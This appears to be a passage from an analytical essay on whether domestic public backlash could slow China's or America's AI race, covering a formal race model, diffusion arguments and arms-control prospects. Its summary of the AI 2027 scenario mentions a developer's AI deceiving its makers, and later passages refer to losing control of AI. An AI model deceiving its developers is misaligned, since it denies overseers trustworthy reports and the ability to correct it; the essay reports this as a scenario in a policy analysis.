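Aschenbrenner briefly considers what might slow China down. The government might be incompetent, or the party might see AI as a threat and impose "stifling regulation", but he "wouldn't count on it". He advises Americans to plan for a "full-throated Chinese AGI effort". He does not consider whether angry workers and residents might slow that effort.

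In AI 2027, a scenario that a group of forecasters published in 2025, China is short of chips and sends all its new ones to a single site, the Centralized Development Zone. The site holds about 10 percent of the world's AI computing power, as much as a leading American company. China then steals the best American model. With China only months behind, the American developer has to decide whether to keep going despite signs that its AI is deceiving it. AI 2027's own summary includes a public outcry in the United States over that deception, but no public reaction in China.

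People in Washington also apply the assumption to diffusion, the spread of AI through the economy. Scanlon writes that they often picture China adopting AI without the political arguments that slow democracies down. The Chinese cases of backlash are good evidence about diffusion but much weaker evidence about frontier development, the training of the most capable models.

### A model of the race

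*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) shows how a race could push competitors into taking risks that none would take alone. In its model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

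Each team values a disaster at 0, the success of its own AI at 1, and the success of a rival's AI at 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team with e = 0 does not care who wins, while a team with e = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it, which is the difference between s for its own AI and s(1 − e) for a rival's. The cost is a higher chance of disaster in a race it would have won anyway. It had a 1/n chance of winning, so the cost is ε/n. Teams keep cutting safety until the gain equals the cost, which happens when

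s = μ / (e × n)

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. At that point no team can do better by changing only its own choice, a situation that economists call a Nash equilibrium.

With two teams, enmity e = 1 and μ = 1, each team chooses a safety level of s = 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams it is 80 percent. With two teams and enmity of 0.5, the risk disappears. A higher μ also lowers the risk, because capability then counts for more relative to cutting corners.

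Information about capabilities makes the race more dangerous in this model. At e = 1, the risk rises from 50 to 67 percent if each of the two teams knows its own capability, since a team that knows it is weak has more reason to gamble. The risk is also 67 percent if all capabilities are public. At e = 0.5, it is zero with no information, 56 percent when each team knows only its own capability and 42 percent when all capabilities are public. The risk with public capabilities is therefore lower when the rivals are less hostile.

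The model assumes a single race with one prize, and its teams have no voters, workers or neighbours to worry about.

### Adding a domestic cost

One way to include the public is to make winning less attractive. Suppose that a government whose own AI succeeds then has to deal with unemployment and protest at home, at a cost of d. Success is now worth 1 − d. The advantage of winning over losing shrinks from s × e to s(e − d), and a disaster destroys something worth 1 − d instead of 1. Balancing the gain and the cost as before gives

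s = μ(1 − d) / (n(e − d))

The numbers in the table are invented for illustration and are not estimates for any country. In this example, two teams have the same domestic cost, μ = 1, and no information about capabilities.

| Enmity (e) | Risk of disaster with no domestic cost | Risk with a domestic cost of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 17% | 0% |
| 0.8 | 37.5% | 33% |
| 1.0 | 50% | 50% |

Fear of unrest makes both governments more careful when they are only moderately hostile to each other. When hostility is at its maximum, this fear has no effect, because it reduces the benefit of winning and the loss from a disaster by the same proportion.

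The result also depends on where the unrest comes from. If a rival's AI caused the same disruption in a government's own country, the government could not avoid the unrest by losing the race, and it would have less to protect from disaster. At e = 0.8 the risk would then rise from 37.5 to 50 percent. For China, the assumption that a government's own AI causes the unrest seems closer to the truth, since the disputes there have been about taxis, delivery apps and jobs that Chinese companies control.

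Public opposition could also slow one team down. When all capabilities are public, the leading team chooses a safety level of Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the next team. With e = 1 and a lead of 0.4, its safety level is 0.4. If opposition slows the second team and widens the lead to 0.5, the leader's safety level rises to 0.5. If opposition slows the leader and narrows the lead to 0.3, the level falls to 0.3. Aschenbrenner similarly argues that a two-year lead leaves room for safety work, while a two-month lead leaves none.

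### Scanlon on disruption

Scanlon, of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues that the party's fear of unrest and job losses may make China worse at spreading disruptive kinds of AI than Americans tend to think. Part of her evidence is that Chinese local governments often answer citizens' queries, but this is weak support because replying requires little of an official.

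The freeze on Baidu's permits and the reported limit on Meituan's driverless delivery vehicles are better evidence, though the freeze did not stop Baidu's fleet in Wuhan from growing. The October 2026 guidelines on jobs, published after Scanlon's article, move in the direction she predicted but put few firm limits on companies. This evidence suggests that China will spread AI more slowly in trades where many people could lose their work at once and protest together. It doesn't show that China will be slower overall, and Scanlon leaves that question open.

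Public resistance may grow as AI spreads. In *How China's AI diffusion plan could backfire*, Singer, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, warns that China's plan to spread AI could succeed too well and cause disruption faster than the state can manage it. Singer's example is students who start a degree at 18 and find their field transformed by the time they graduate at 22. If such graduates cannot find work, they would be a larger and better-connected group than Wuhan's taxi drivers.

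The state can also stop a particular use of AI quickly. During the 2025 university entrance exam, Chinese technology companies switched off AI functions across the country for four days to prevent cheating, without having to stop training models.

### Ding on diffusion and power

Public resistance to deployment would matter a lot if national power came mostly from using AI widely. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, has made the best-known case that it does. In *China's AI Implementation Gap*, he describes AI as a general-purpose technology, like electricity, that keeps improving, has uses in almost every industry and yields its benefits only when those industries change how they work. He argues that the United States rose economically between 1870 and 1914 more by adapting machine tools across almost all of its industries than by dominating new inventions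 in electricity or chemicals.

*Explaining China's Diffusion Deficit* (Foreign Policy Research Institute, 2024) uses the Soviet Union as a warning. By 1970 the Soviet Union spent a larger share of its national output on research than any other country. A comparison of countries across nine areas of technology ranked it best at pioneering innovations and worst at spreading them through the economy. Its productivity growth slowed in the 1970s.

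Ding thinks China has a similar weakness. In 2018 more than 85 percent of American firms used cloud computing, over twice the Chinese rate. In 2020 and 2021 China had 29 universities that met a basic standard for training AI engineers, compared with 159 in the United States. In an interview with the South China Morning Post, reproduced in Climateer Investing's *China vs. USA* (2026), Ding described the contest as a "diffusion marathon" that will take decades.

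If Ding is right, the Chinese public has some influence over the part of the competition that matters most. But the obstacles he identifies are a shortage of skilled workers, weak links between universities and industry, and rules on data and censorship, not public opposition. He also told the China Leadership Monitor that party-led development works for high-speed rail but is much less effective for a technology that small businesses have to adopt for themselves.

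Several of Ding's figures also predate the AI Plus plan, and China has done much better with robots than with business software. It accounted for 54 percent of the world's industrial robot installations in 2024, according to *China closes the AI model gap*, CIW's summary of Stanford University's 2026 AI Index. Ding's evidence is a good reason not to equate having the best models with national power, but it no longer settles how fast China is adopting AI.

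### Ó hÉigeartaigh on the race story

Scanlon questions whether China could race without opposition at home, while others question whether it is racing to AGI at all. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a University of Cambridge professor who studies AI risk, and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, wrote in The Wire China in 2025 that China "does not appear to be racing towards AGI". They found that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted AGI was close, that its leaders had not made AGI a national target and that there was no sign of a large state project like the Manhattan Project. They argued that the real race was between American companies, which used the threat of China to resist regulation.

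Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, based on a paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, gives more evidence. The AI Plus plan does not mention AGI or superintelligence, and the five-year plan of March 2026 mentions general AI only as something to "explore development paths" for. By May 2026 the government had made no concerted move to gather computing power in one place, as it does in *AI 2027*. According to the article, Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, reportedly told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", but one official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

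Matthew Johnson disagrees. His *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* (2025) describes AGI as a top-priority project in the party's increasingly centralised technology planning. He points to the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, which the city government and the science ministry helped found in 2020. The institute is evidence of state interest in AGI, but it does not show that Beijing is copying the American approach, because its head, Zhu Songchun, doubts that scaling up language models alone will lead to AGI.

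More recent signs are mixed. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), based on the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai that July, reported that Chinese labs saw AGI as one long-term goal among several and defined it as AI "smart enough to do human work". But DeepSeek, one of the country's best-known model developers, was now partly state-owned, and news organisations reported that Beijing was considering limits on exporting its most advanced models. Beijing seems to regard leading models as a strategic asset without running the kind of crash programme that Aschenbrenner expects.

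China's leaders could still decide to race. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, also conclude that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, but warn that the United States could provoke it into doing so. Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument is about what China's leaders want, so it would not be reassuring if they changed their minds. Whether the public could then stop them is a separate question.

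His point about companies does affect the race model, where n is the number of competing teams from any country. With five equal teams, e = 1 and no information, the risk of disaster is 80 percent. If the only Chinese team dropped out, the risk would fall to 75 percent.

### Frontier models have few visible victims

Someone who thinks China can race unopposed could accept almost everything in the Chinese cases and reply that they are about deployment. Training a model doesn't put anyone out of work while it is under way, and it doesn't block roads as a robotaxi can or require face scans as an entry gate can. The government kept funding research into genetically modified crops while keeping modified rice off farms, and it could likewise fund AI research while restricting deployment.

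Some of the training also takes place outside China. Graylin and colleagues report that Chinese labs still train their most advanced models largely on foreign chips, which they use through offshore partners. People who object to living near those data centres would have to complain to another government.

Rivalry also gives leaders a reason to override complaints. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, argue that Beijing has swung between controlling AI and promoting it depending on how it sees its technological and economic position. The clearest swing followed the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. In April 2023 the internet regulator published draft rules that would have required developers to verify the truthfulness of their training data, which is close to impossible for text collected from across the internet. According to Sheehan, top leaders' priorities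 then began to shift from control to catching up. The regulator greatly weakened its rules, and the leadership put the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, in charge of coordinating AI policy.

If competition could make the party relax its control over information, which it guards closely, it could probably also make the party ignore displaced workers' complaints. Public anger may even speed up the adoption of some kinds of AI, as it did when unrest led police to buy facial recognition.

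The same pattern suggests that complaints might count for more when the government feels close to the United States in AI, because it then has more room to worry about workers. Beijing's first measures on AI and jobs came in the second half of 2025, after DeepSeek and other Chinese developers had narrowed the gap with American ones. By March 2026, China's best model trailed the leading American one by only 2.7 percent on Arena, a ranking based on users' preferences, according to CIW. But the weak job market explains the timing at least as well, and a new American breakthrough could make catching up the priority again.

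This reply is convincing for the next few years, but frontier development is expensive, and some of the money comes from customers and investors who care about deployment.

### How slower deployment could reach the frontier

Public backlash in China can currently do little to slow AI development by reducing revenue. Restricting AI at work would leave companies with less income to spend on training, but Graylin and colleagues found that text models and general assistants earned little meaningful revenue inside China, and that an increasing share of Chinese labs' income came from abroad. Video generation was the exception, since Chinese customers do pay for it. Domestic restrictions would hurt more if Chinese firms began to buy large amounts of AI to replace staff, which is also when workers would be most likely to object.

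Deployment matters more as a source of training data for robots and self-driving cars than for language models. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) describes China's strategy as seeking leadership through widespread adoption and constant improvement. A robotaxi company collects driving data only where its cars are allowed to run, so a permit freeze deprives it of data as well as fares. Graylin and colleagues name software and training as the main weaknesses of Chinese robots, and data from more robots at work would help with both. Language models learn mostly from text that already exists. Many Chinese developers also let anyone download their models, and they receive no usage data from people who run those models on their own computers.

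Investment probably matters most over a decade, though the evidence is indirect. Private investors put $12.4 billion into Chinese AI in 2025 and $285.9 billion into American AI, according to CIW, although Chinese state funds make the real gap smaller. Investors who expect officials to block profitable uses will invest less. The state can replace some of that money, and Graylin and colleagues write that DeepSeek's valuation partly reflects expected government support. But the state's money also depends on growth. Ding cites estimates that growth in China's total factor productivity, its output for a given amount of labour and capital, fell from 2.8 percent a year in the decade before the global financial crisis to 0.7 percent in the decade after. If public resistance kept AI from reversing that decline, Beijing would eventually have less to spend on everything, including AI training.

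None of these links would stop a determined government from paying for a few very large training runs. For now, chips are a much tighter limit. Practitioners told Graylin that Huawei's AI chips were about two generations behind the leading foreign ones.

### Public pressure in the United States

China's speed matters to the race only relative to America's, and the American public can also slow AI down. Americans can vote, sue and lobby state legislatures. They may also have more influence than Chinese citizens over frontier development itself, because training depends on power stations and data centres that need local permission. Aschenbrenner expects electricity to limit the largest American projects more than chips will, and he blames environmental review, permitting and regulation for delays of up to a decade.

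American companies have for years cited competition with China to oppose limits on AI. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, told the Senate that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors, Transformer reports. In 2021 China's highest court gave residents the right to refuse face scans when entering their own housing compounds. In 2024 opponents of a California bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models warned that it would "let China take the lead on AI". In 2025 a political fund backed by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz raised over $100 million to support candidates who favour AI.

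The head of a lobbying group funded by Meta has claimed that Chinese propaganda is trying to persuade Americans to stop building data centres. Such claims make domestic critics look like agents of a rival. American talk of a race has a similar effect in China. At the 2025 Shanghai conference, a Chinese participant said that the American AI plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance, made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety measures. In the race model, this kind of talk raises enmity in both countries, and when enmity is high, public anger has less influence on what either government does.

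It is uncertain how much Americans have slowed frontier development so far. Ferguson (2026), a historian at Stanford's Hoover Institution, wrote in June that public disquiet was growing but that neither the race between companies nor the one between superpowers was meaningfully regulated. He saw only financial and physical constraints on them. Local opposition to a data centre can become a physical constraint, so the public may already have had more effect than the lack of regulation suggests.

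The comparison therefore gives little support to the claim that democracy alone puts the United States at a disadvantage. Chinese officials have made concessions mainly on uses of AI that people can see, while American opposition may more directly affect the data centers needed for training. If so, backlash could narrow America's lead in frontier AI even as China deploys some kinds of AI more slowly than Americans expect.

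### Agreements to slow down

Aschenbrenner calls the hope for a safety treaty "fanciful". He argues that any government that took superintelligence seriously enough to sign would also see that breaking the agreement could bring lasting dominance. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) share his premise that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, but they argue that racing would raise the risk of war between great powers and of losing control of the AI. They conclude that a government that cares about survival should prefer a world in which nobody races. They call this a trust dilemma, in which each side would hold back if it were confident that the other would too.

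Domestic pressure could help with that trust. If sudden mass unemployment would hurt Beijing at home, Americans have reason to believe it would keep a promise to spread AI gradually. The two governments could also discuss the pace of automation without first agreeing on how dangerous superintelligence is. That makes jobs a more promising subject than loss of control, which Graylin thinks is unlikely to interest Chinese regulators, whose idea of AI safety is mostly about controlling information.

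Some Chinese participants were also interested in technical cooperation, and several in Shanghai suggested, without prompting, international standards for safety evaluation modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency's work. Graylin thought that cooperation against people who misuse AI for cyber, biological or chemical attacks had a good chance. But the Chinese side doubted that the United States would honour an agreement, and in June 2026 Ferguson saw little sign of one on AI arms control.

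The Chinese public could do much less to enforce a limit on training frontier AI models. When a city breaks a promise to close a chemical plant, people living nearby can see the smoke. If a lab secretly trained a larger model than a treaty allowed, only its staff and suppliers would be likely to notice, and censors could silence them. Americans would also have trouble noticing a secret project in their own country. An agreement to limit training would therefore need inspections, records of chip sales or some other check that does not depend on public anger.
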